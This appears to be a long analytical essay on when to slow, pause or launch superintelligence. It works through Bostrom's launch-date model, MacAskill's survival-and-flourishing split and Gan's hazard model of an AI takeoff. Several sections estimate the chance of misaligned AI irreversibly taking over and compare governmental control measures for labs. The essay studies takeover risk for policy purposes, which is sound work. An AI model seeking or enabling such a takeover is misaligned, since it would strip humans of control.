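The main objection to the person-affecting view is that even existing people care about more than their own years of life. They want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom agrees, but replies that some of these wishes are reasons to hurry, such as wanting one's parents to have happy lives. He defends the view as one part of a more complicated ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament", that is worth studying separately. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but a government that acted on the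 result alone would give no weight to other moral views.

Even someone who thinks only about their own life has to decide how much a very long one is worth. *Utility curvature* is how quickly extra consumption or extra life loses value as a person has more of it. We can measure it by offering a gamble. A person with 40 years left can keep them, or take a gamble in which they either live 1,000 years or die immediately. The table shows the lowest chance of winning that the person should accept for prizes of 1,000 years and a billion years, under three ways of valuing years of life.

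| Value of living y more years | Lowest acceptable chance of 1,000 years | Lowest acceptable chance of a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| y (no curvature) | 4% | 0.000004% |
| √y | 20% | 0.02% |
| ln(1 + y) | 54% | 18% |

The lowest chance of survival a person would accept is the value of 40 years divided by the value of the prize. With the logarithm, 40 years are worth 3.71 and 1,000 years are worth 6.91, so a person would need at least a 54 percent chance of survival and would refuse any risk of immediate death above 46 percent. A person who values every year equally would accept a risk of up to 96 percent for the same thousand years. These two people could make opposite choices about the same AI launch, even if they agreed on how safe it was.

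Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the value of extra healthy years and greater mental powers need not fall off sharply, in which case even a remote chance of living for billions of years could be worth a great deal. But in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), he says that an ordinary person probably doesn't value a billion years of life a million times more than a hundred years. The later claim better describes how most people choose, but it doesn't show that they would be right to choose that way if they could stay healthy and keep finding new things to do.

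*Prioritarian weighting*, which is separate from curvature, gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom finds that it makes the best launch date for existing people even earlier.

Impersonal views can also have curvature. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and a restored natural world. Hardly anyone would swap it for a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better. But if the value of a future rises in proportion to the wellbeing in it, the swap is worth making whenever the better future contains over a thousand times as much wellbeing. An impersonal view can avoid this conclusion if value levels off as total wellbeing grows, so that no future, however large, is worth such odds. The view then rejects the most extreme gambles but still gives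 weight to future people's wellbeing.

### Survival is not enough

A world that avoids extinction could still end up under a permanent dictatorship, or treat billions of digital minds as property. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, therefore splits the value of the future into two factors. S is the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all the future's value. F is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, on a scale where 0 is extinction and 1 is the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. Futures without survival add nothing, or almost nothing, so

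expected value = S × F

Suppose that the slow path has the better chance of survival but the fast path leads to a better world for the survivors, perhaps because freer countries are still in the lead when advanced AI arrives:

slow path: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

fast path: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The fast path is better despite its higher risk. The slow path would be better if its F were above 0.533. Someone who only minimizes risk would choose the slow path without considering F, which would be slightly worse in this case and much worse in some others.

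*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this risk from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would lower the value of the future by 5 percent. If the best future available without the government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

MacAskill thinks F is usually the bigger problem. He puts S above 80 percent and F below 10 percent. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, eliminating all risk of catastrophe would add only 0.02 to the value of the future, the same as raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent.

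His low estimate for F is open to dispute. If value levels off early, a common-sense utopia may already be close to the best possible future, and F could be near 1. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would gradually approach the best course, which is another reason for optimism. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up the universe, some using their shares well and others badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in the middle. These replies give reason to doubt that survival guarantees a near-perfect future, but they don't show that F is as low as 10 percent.

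A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* raises a problem with the division. Most permanent mistakes about power or values might leave a future less than 10 percent as good as it could have been. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so they would lower S instead of F. Counting them this way doesn't change the product of S and F. An analyst who lowers S for permanent dictatorships has to raise F to match, because the surviving futures no longer include them. The analyst would go wrong by counting only extinction and AI takeover in S and then assuming that everything else is fine.

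Multiplying the average S by the average F can also mislead, because the two are probably related. MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, while the badly run one has a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. Eliminating the risk adds only 0.0038 to expected value, rather than the 0.02 found by multiplying the average risk of 20 percent by the average F of 10 percent, because catastrophes nearly always happen in the badly run world. If a slowdown mostly saves worlds like these, its benefit is smaller than the extra chance of survival suggests. MacAskill notes that the relationship could go the other way. If AI can get much more out of each unit of computing power than it does today, takeover may be more likely, but the future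 could also be worth more if humanity avoids it.

### How speed might change the value of surviving

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares futures in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to learn about the challenges, and the takeoff would probably be slower, so institutions could respond to problems as they appear. A sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, or for a hasty choice of values to become permanent. But a later date also gives China more time to catch up, and the note predicts worse outcomes if an authoritarian government leads. People would also spend more years with dangerous technologies but without the superintelligence that might protect against them.

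The version of *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* on Forethought's website includes estimates by its authors, Mia Taylor and MacAskill. Each figure assumes that AI doesn't take over and that the problems in the rows above it haven't occurred. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
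| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect and bargain well enough to act on those values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future without AI takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the four above it, though Taylor's percentages for 2045 multiply to about 0.16. Both authors rate 2035 highest. They disagree by a factor of about four on how good the future will be, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about the values of people in power. This disagreement hardly affects the ranking of the dates.

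If these estimates are right, the length of the delay matters a lot. The authors also think that AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so 2035 is better than 2027 on both factors. Moving from 2035 to 2045 might reduce the risk further, but on MacAskill's figures the chance of survival would have to rise 1.58-fold to offset the fall in F. That is impossible if the chance of survival in 2035 is already above about 63 percent. Taylor's figures require an even larger rise.

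The authors put little trust in the numbers. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 could have ranked first if they had made the estimates on a different day. But leaving F out of the comparison would amount to guessing that F is the same at every speed.

The difference between 0.21 and 0.27 is also not the causal effect of an eight-year delay. AI may arrive late because it is hard to improve, which would also slow the takeoff. Pausing work on AI that is easy to improve would delay its arrival without slowing the takeoff.

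The effect on F also depends on how people slow AI down. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) favours slowing the takeoff because this would postpone many potentially irreversible decisions at once, including how to divide resources in space and what rights to give AI systems. One way is to give a single country or project a large enough lead that it can go slowly, but this risks leaving the leader with nearly all the power. MacAskill prefers versions that spread power among several companies within the leading country, among a coalition of democracies, or across a fully global project.

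To persuade rivals to accept such a lead, the leader could promise them a share of the benefits. MacAskill argues that a country should prefer 80 percent of a very large pie to an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. This preference again depends on utility curvature, since a country that valued every slice equally would be indifferent. Sharing power could also change which speed is better. Suppose the slow path with an S of 0.9 and an F of 0.5 depends on one dominant government. If a coalition could make the transition equally safe and raise F to 0.55, the slow path would be worth 0.495, more than the fast path's 0.48.

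## Estimating how speed changes the risk of catastrophe

Every example so far has assumed risk levels for the slow and fast paths. Those risks are hard to estimate because slowing down has two opposing effects. It gives people more time to learn how to make AI safe, but it also means they live longer with AI that isn't safe yet.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, so it builds up with every month spent at that level. *Step hazard* comes from each advance in capability, such as training a model whose behaviour nobody has seen before, and it is the same however long the advance takes. A mountaineer faces state hazard from cold and thin air during each night near the summit, and step hazard from a possible fall on each stretch of the climb.

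Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this distinction to isolate the effect of speed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. The state hazard at capability F is h(F) per month, and the step hazard is k(F) per unit of capability gained. During a short time dt, capability rises by dF, and the cumulative hazard grows by

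h(F) × dt + k(F) × dF

If t′(F) is the number of months that each unit of capability takes at level F, then dt = t′(F) × dF. Adding up over the whole takeoff gives

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Speed affects only the first term, the total state hazard. In an invented example, a takeoff has two stages of six months each. The state hazard is 1 percent a month in the first stage and 3 percent a month in the second, and the advances in each stage add a step hazard of 0.1. The cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.44, which is a 36 percent risk of catastrophe. If both stages take twice as long, the total state hazard doubles from 0.24 to 0.48, the step hazard stays at 0.2, and the risk rises to 49 percent.

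A slower path is therefore more dangerous if nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer. The extra months add the least risk when they come early. Doubling the length of the first stage alone adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard, compared with 0.18 for the second.

If a lab pauses while its systems are still fairly harmless, and its stock of chips keeps growing, it will later cross the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. A pause only helps in this way if faster progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous, which people who worry about an overhang doubt.

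Stopping technological development isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists, because the state hazard continues for as long as people remain at that level of technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is then typically above zero, partly because new technology can protect people from older technology.

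### When to stop waiting

The simplest version of the problem has a single launch. Suppose that launching superintelligence at time t has a probability p(t) of going well, and that until then humanity faces a background hazard, b, from other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, which a successful launch would end. The chance of a good outcome is

e^(−bt) × p(t)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate b and increases the second at the rate p′(t)/p(t), where p′(t) is how fast p is rising. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

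p′(t) / p(t) > b

Gan credits this condition to a 2021 model by Damon Binder and builds a model on it. If safety work makes the launch risk fall at a constant rate r, then p′ is r times the remaining risk, and it is best to launch when that risk has fallen to b / (b + r).

Suppose that the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. If the background hazard is 0.5 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk reaches 0.005 / 0.205, or 2.4 percent, which takes about ten and a half years. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the threshold is 4.8 percent, which takes about seven years to reach. A government that cares only about its own survival, and thinks it has a 5 percent chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies, would launch today.

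The rule can give the wrong answer if safety progress is uneven. If researchers will make no progress for two years and then have a breakthrough, the condition fails today, but waiting for the breakthrough could still be the better choice. The decision depends on the whole future path of p(t), not just its current slope.

### Why slow takeoffs may get more safety work

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would attract far more safety work than a fast one. Researchers who start before advanced AI exists have to guess what it will look like, so some of their work will be useless. During a slow takeoff they could study the real systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. The public would also have time to notice, and if people came to worry about AI as much as climate change, the total amount of safety work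 might be hundreds of times what came before. Researchers could also do more of the work in sequence, with each project building on the last.

The essay concludes that people should push for a slow takeoff when they can, but aim today's safety research at a fast one. To see why, suppose that a slow takeoff will get 10,000 researcher-years of safety work and a fast one only 100. Another 100 researcher-years would double the total in the fast case but add just 1 percent in the slow one.

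The second conclusion might fail if alignment is very hard. Doubling the tiny effort made in a fast takeoff could then achieve nothing, while in a slow takeoff researchers might get close enough to a solution for a bit more work to be decisive. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked about difficulty, and the reply was that difficulty calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is.

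The first conclusion needs updating if AI does much of the safety research. Even a short takeoff could then include an enormous amount of research, though people would have little time to check it. The point about public concern holds up better, since faster AI doesn't by itself make legislatures deliberate faster. But the "hundreds of times" figure is a guess about how society would respond, and the essay doesn't estimate how much risk the extra work would remove.

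### Three uses for the same chips

In Gan's model, the effect of speed on the risk of catastrophe depends on a single number, safety productivity. The model covers one lab during the takeoff period, which it defines as starting when AI fully automates software engineering. Catastrophe here means that humans irreversibly lose control over misaligned AI.

The lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50 percent of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used for it, so four times as much computing power makes capability research twice as fast. Better models also speed up research, making it ten times as fast for the same computing power by the end of the takeoff. Together these effects make research 28 times as fast after 18 months, and the lab covers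 the top half of the capability range in the last three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again. Half of the usual rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the lab also learns from watching the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. If the lab moves everything into safety research, it increases that share from 5 to 100 percent, a factor of 20, but it learns only

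0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74

times as fast.

### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

Gan takes the scenario's risk figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which this forecasting group published a week after the July letter. The group lists four ways for the US government to slow AI companies down:

1. a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
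2. minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research;
3. a rule that companies can only use a model for AI research if they finished training it at least nine months earlier;
4. a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The second option requires companies to publish their safety work because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors. The group thinks the fourth option would be best if done well, but it is also the hardest to do well.

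To illustrate that option, the group imagines a full-speed takeoff that lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the limit on risk reduces that chance to about 40 percent. Both percentages are example judgements rather than measurements. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Gan turns the judgements into an estimate of safety productivity as follows.

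1. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.386. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.40) = 0.511.
2. Gan assumes that the limit on risk works like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share and the lab gets no new chips.
3. If each month of the pause removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, about 35.6 percent of it is left after a year, and 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493.
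4. The pause itself adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous.
5. The total is 0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511, or a 40 percent risk.

Gan chose 8.3 percent because it produces this answer, so the calculation isn't evidence that a pause would work. Other values give very different results, as the table shows with the full-speed risk kept at 75 percent.

| Safety productivity compared with Gan's fit | Later hazard removed per month | Risk after a 12-month pause |
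|---|---|---|
| Double | 15.8% | 17% |
| Same | 8.3% | 40% |
| Half | 4.2% | 57% |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 67% |
| Zero | 0% | 76% |

The second step is also open to doubt. Gan's companion paper on competing labs, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as a modelling assumption. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff, when smarter AI can help with the research. If a year of slowdown reduces risk more when it comes late, the fit overestimates how much an early pause can reduce it.

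The group's proposed limit of 1 percent per company per month is close to the average of 0.95 percent that results from spreading a cumulative hazard of 0.511 evenly over three companies and 18 months. But a limit on risk is supposed to make the takeoff longer, and if the takeoff lasts 30 months, the same cumulative hazard allows only 0.57 percent per company per month.

### Promising both safety and speed

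A government might want to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. A year is about how long the AI Futures Project estimates China would need to catch up if the US stopped. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and asks how productive safety research must be for a lab to keep both promises.

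Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore needs S to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month and reaches that level in 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff and the permitted year of delay, so safety research must be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as in Gan's fit. At that productivity, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of computing power removes 4.8 percent of later hazard. If it removes less, no rule for dividing computing power can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

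This minimum is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building the final model, so Gan looks for a workable plan and finds one called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance its AI. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety research. The lab reaches each point on that path exactly a year later than it otherwise would have.

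Learn-then-replay meets both guarantees if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value, a threshold called its *productivity bound*. The plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at that bound and a 2 percent risk at the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

Customers would get nothing for two and a half years. Over five years, the lab would lose only 13 percent of the value of its services, because AI quality and computing power grow so fast that most of the value comes near the end. A company that has to pay its bills in the first two years might fail before then. If the government knows that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, the lab can learn for just 7.5 months, keep serving some customers during the replay, and lose 4.1 percent, but the risk is then 8 percent instead of 2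 percent.

The ceiling alone does not ensure a low total risk. A hazard held at the ceiling of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until the end.

### What a year of delay buys

Gan also compares several simpler rules, and the table uses those results to show the risk that remains under each. Every rule except the one without delay holds some capability back by a full year, and the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every column.

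| Rule | Fitted safety productivity | A quarter of it | Triples during the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| More safety research paid for by customers, no delay | 46% | 68% | 39% |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Monthly ceiling, met by slowing down | 65% | over 99% | 10% |
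| Only older models used for AI research | 68% | 87% | 56% |

A year of delay can reduce the risk to 16 percent or barely reduce it, depending on when it comes and what the lab does with its chips. If safety research is weak, some slowdowns make a catastrophe more likely. The ceiling does worst in that case because the lab slows down only once its models are dangerous, then spends many months with them while learning little.

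These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's view that a limit on risk is better than fixed shares of computing power. In the table, the limit beats fixed shares only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, which the group expects and which may well happen. The group's version of the limit would also reward companies for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design, while Gan's lab can only slow down and do more safety research. The table is therefore better evidence against slowing down late with nothing useful to do than against limits on risk in general.

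A lab can also reduce the risk a good deal without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), customers give up services worth about 2.1 months of the takeoff-period average. The lab uses most of the freed computing power for safety research early on, when it protects against nearly all of the danger ahead. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, and every capability still arrives on time. Letting the lab cut capability research too lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

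Slowing down matters more once customers have given up a lot. If they sacrifice six times as much, customer-funded safety research reduces the risk to 30 percent. A mix that also slows capability research reduces it to between 14.5 and 21 percent, depending on whether customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. Anyone arguing for slowing AI down therefore has to show that the delay provides a benefit that more safety research at the same speed would not.

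### Pausing now or later

The value of a short pause at any point in the takeoff, in cumulative hazard avoided per month, is

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current state hazard. At the start of Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. Later on, A shrinks because some of the danger has passed, while w grows because the models are more dangerous to have around. By month 15.9 a pause at the usual safety share does more harm than good.

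Pausing later can still be better if m rises enough. Suppose that a month's pause now removes 5 percent of a remaining hazard of 1 and causes a loss of 0.002, for a net benefit of 0.048. A year from now, the remaining hazard will be 0.8 and a month's pause will cause a loss of 0.015. The net benefit of pausing then is 0.041 if a month of research removes 7 percent of the remaining hazard, but 0.057 if it removes 9 percent.

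The value of m might rise because stronger models can make safety research more productive, which is also why Bostrom's 2026 paper allows for pauses late in development. Later knowledge might also count for more because what researchers learn about today's models may not apply to very different ones, and later knowledge has less time to go out of date. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves research chips to safety, followed by a repeat of the full-speed path.

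| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triple | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triple | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both things happen, and even then by just three points. Waiting too long could be much worse. Half of the capability gains come in the last three months, so a government that planned to pause in month 9 and argued about it until month 16 would miss most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about plans to wait until AI fully automates software engineering. The government may change its mind in the meantime, or AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that it has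 reached this one.

Gan's result is consistent with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models in 2023 were far from automating their own development, so almost all of the hazard was still ahead in 2026 and society lost little protection by waiting to pause. Once the takeoff is under way, each month of waiting shortens the remaining period in which safety research could reduce the risk.

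### Lower starting risks

Many people think that 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan then reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. If a year's pause cuts the hazard by the same proportion as before, these risks fall to about 10, 3.8 and 1.9 percent.

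The required safety productivity is still 0.57 of the fitted value for any plan and 0.69 for learn-then-replay. It doesn't change because Gan's reruns lower the ceiling, from 4.92 percent a month to 0.18 percent in the lowest case, along with the starting risk, so the final model is always about 57 times too dangerous. If the starting risk were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 4.92 percent, the final model would be only about 12 times too dangerous, and the 0.57 minimum would fall to about 0.35.

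The value of a delay depends on the starting risk. The same pause avoids 35 percentage points of risk when the starting risk is 75 percent, but only about 3 points when it is 5 percent. Someone could reasonably accept a year without new cures for the larger reduction but not for the smaller one.

A different set of judgements raises doubts about long delays. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes scenarios with different amounts of political support for safety. In Plan A, international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, while in Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In a forum comment, Charbel Raphael lists a takeover risk of 7 percent for Plan A, 13 percent for Plan B and 75 percent for the scenario with the least safety effort. The estimated risk is only 6 percentage points lower in Plan A than in Plan B, despite the longer delay.

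Going from Plan B to Plan A therefore roughly halves the cumulative hazard, from 0.139 to 0.073. At Gan's fitted rate, eight more years of safety research would divide it by nearly 4,000. A world capable of Plan A would also have more cooperative governments, which should make the gap in hazard larger. The natural explanation is that the first months of safety work achieve much more than later ones. Gan's constant rate of 8.3 percent may be reasonable for a delay of about a year, but extending it to a decade would make almost any long delay appear hugely beneficial.

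### What the model leaves out

Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rules and that regulators can measure the hazard. In the model, the lab's computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, although a real company limited to a small research share might buy more chips to compensate. The model represents rivals only through the one-year deadline. Gan also assumes that the danger stops when the takeoff ends, because highly capable AI still under human control could help keep its successors safe. The model doesn't cover wars over AI or groups of people using it to seize power, and slowing down could make either more or less likely.

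The length of the takeoff affects safety less than it affects the loss from delay. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50 and the bound for learn-then-replay falls from 0.69 to 0.59. But customers would wait four years for any service, and the five-year loss would rise from 13 to 43 percent.

Two other assumptions affect the risk more. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. If a fifth of safety computing power has this effect, the monthly ceiling raises the risk to 99 percent instead of reducing it to 65 percent. Learn-then-replay also depends on lessons from the first model still applying to the last. If half of that knowledge is lost, safety research has to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value for the plan to deliver both promised results, which is more than the AI Futures Project's example figures imply.

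## Calculating the best launch date for people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when someone who cares only about existing people should launch superintelligence, meaning release it at scale. He weighs the deaths that happen while people wait for safer AI against the risk of catastrophe. In his model, a launch either fails and kills everyone at once or succeeds and stops people from ageing.

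### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year and gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch today has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy with the launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when

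x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure does not show that a risk that high is worth taking. At a risk of 96 percent, a launch today would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 56 years but would almost certainly kill everyone, a gamble most people would refuse. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk is 95 percent today and safety research halves it every year. Life expectancy is then 40 years if nobody ever launches, 70 years with a launch today, and about 1,200 years with a launch in 4.8 years. Bostrom says he included the simple case because some opponents of AI claim or imply that even lower risks would reduce life expectancy.

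### Adding the option to wait

The waiting model needs four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07 percent.
- p0 is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105.

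A launch after t years has a risk of p0 × e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E, so its slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero and cancelling common factors gives the risk at which to launch:

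p0 × e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Solving for t gives the best delay, T:

T = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If today's risk is already below the launch level, the best delay is zero.

This is almost the same as the earlier rule of launching when the risk falls to b / (b + r), except that an individual's 2.5 percent chance of dying replaces the background hazard b, so existing people have more reason to hurry than humanity as a whole. With Bostrom's death rates, the delay in the earlier example falls from 10.5 years to 3.1 years.

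| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay first rises and then falls as safety research gets faster. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of people die in that time. If research instead reduces it by 90 percent a year, the risk drops to 2 percent after one year, and further waiting can lower it only slightly. The best delay is longest, at about 3.3 years, when the risk falls by around 25 percent a year.

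If launching now carries a 20 percent risk and research cuts that risk by 10 percent a year, the gain and loss from waiting a year are nearly equal. The research makes the launch about 2 percentage points safer. But the 2.5 percent of people who die that year each lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which lowers the average chance by 2 percentage points. Small changes to the assumptions can therefore move the best launch date by years. If research cut the risk by less than about 9 percent a year, it would be best to launch immediately.

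### Discounting, quality of life and curvature

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows their combined effect when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row replaces Bostrom's utility curve with a logarithmic one.

| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
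| All years count equally | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | 0 | 6.7 years |
| Moderate utility curvature | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Logarithmic curvature instead | about 7 years | about 13 years |

Discounting makes the best launch date later because most of the benefit lies far in the future. The discounted length of a life is 1 divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as 18. Superintelligence then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, and the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent.

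The prospect of a better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. It can also reverse the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life soon. At a 50 percent risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is equally good before and after the launch, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life is twice as good afterwards.

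But no life after the launch, however good, justifies launching regardless of the risk. With a discount rate of 3 percent, a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, people should still wait 3.6 years for an infinitely good life. The better that life would be, the more people lose by dying before the launch, but also the more they lose if the launch fails.

Utility curvature makes people more cautious. Bostrom values a total of x discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to x^0.74. Health economists have estimated exponents between about 0.65 and 0.85, but applying them to lives of many centuries is a big extrapolation. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. This is true for the curves he tests, but using the logarithm from the earlier table of gambles, ln(1 + x), lengthens the best delay from about one year to seven. Someone who would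 refuse those gambles should want a much later launch than Bostrom's main tables suggest.

### Getting there quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom's more realistic version has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system capable enough to launch, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launching it.

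In Phase 1, researchers can only study weaker systems, and the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. In Phase 2, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. Bostrom assumes that progress is fast at first and then slows as they run out of easy improvements:

- 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months
- 25 percent a year for the next year
- 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that
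- 2 percent a year from then on

The first 1.3 years of the pause remove 48 percent of the risk. The same reduction would take nearly 13 years in Phase 1 at 5 percent a year.

The launch rule shows when to end the pause. With a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and no curvature, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 3 percent in the first stage, 12 percent in the second, 37 percent in the third (at 5 percent progress), and 53 percent in the last. If the risk is 50 percent when the pause begins, it falls to 35 percent after the first stage and 26 percent after the second, which is below the third stage's 37 percent threshold, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom's full model, with curvature, gives the same answer.

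Many of the best pauses he calculates end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The case for a short pause therefore depends on a guess about how soon researchers will run out of easy improvements. If progress stayed at 25 percent a year after the first stage, the best pause in this example would last about four years.

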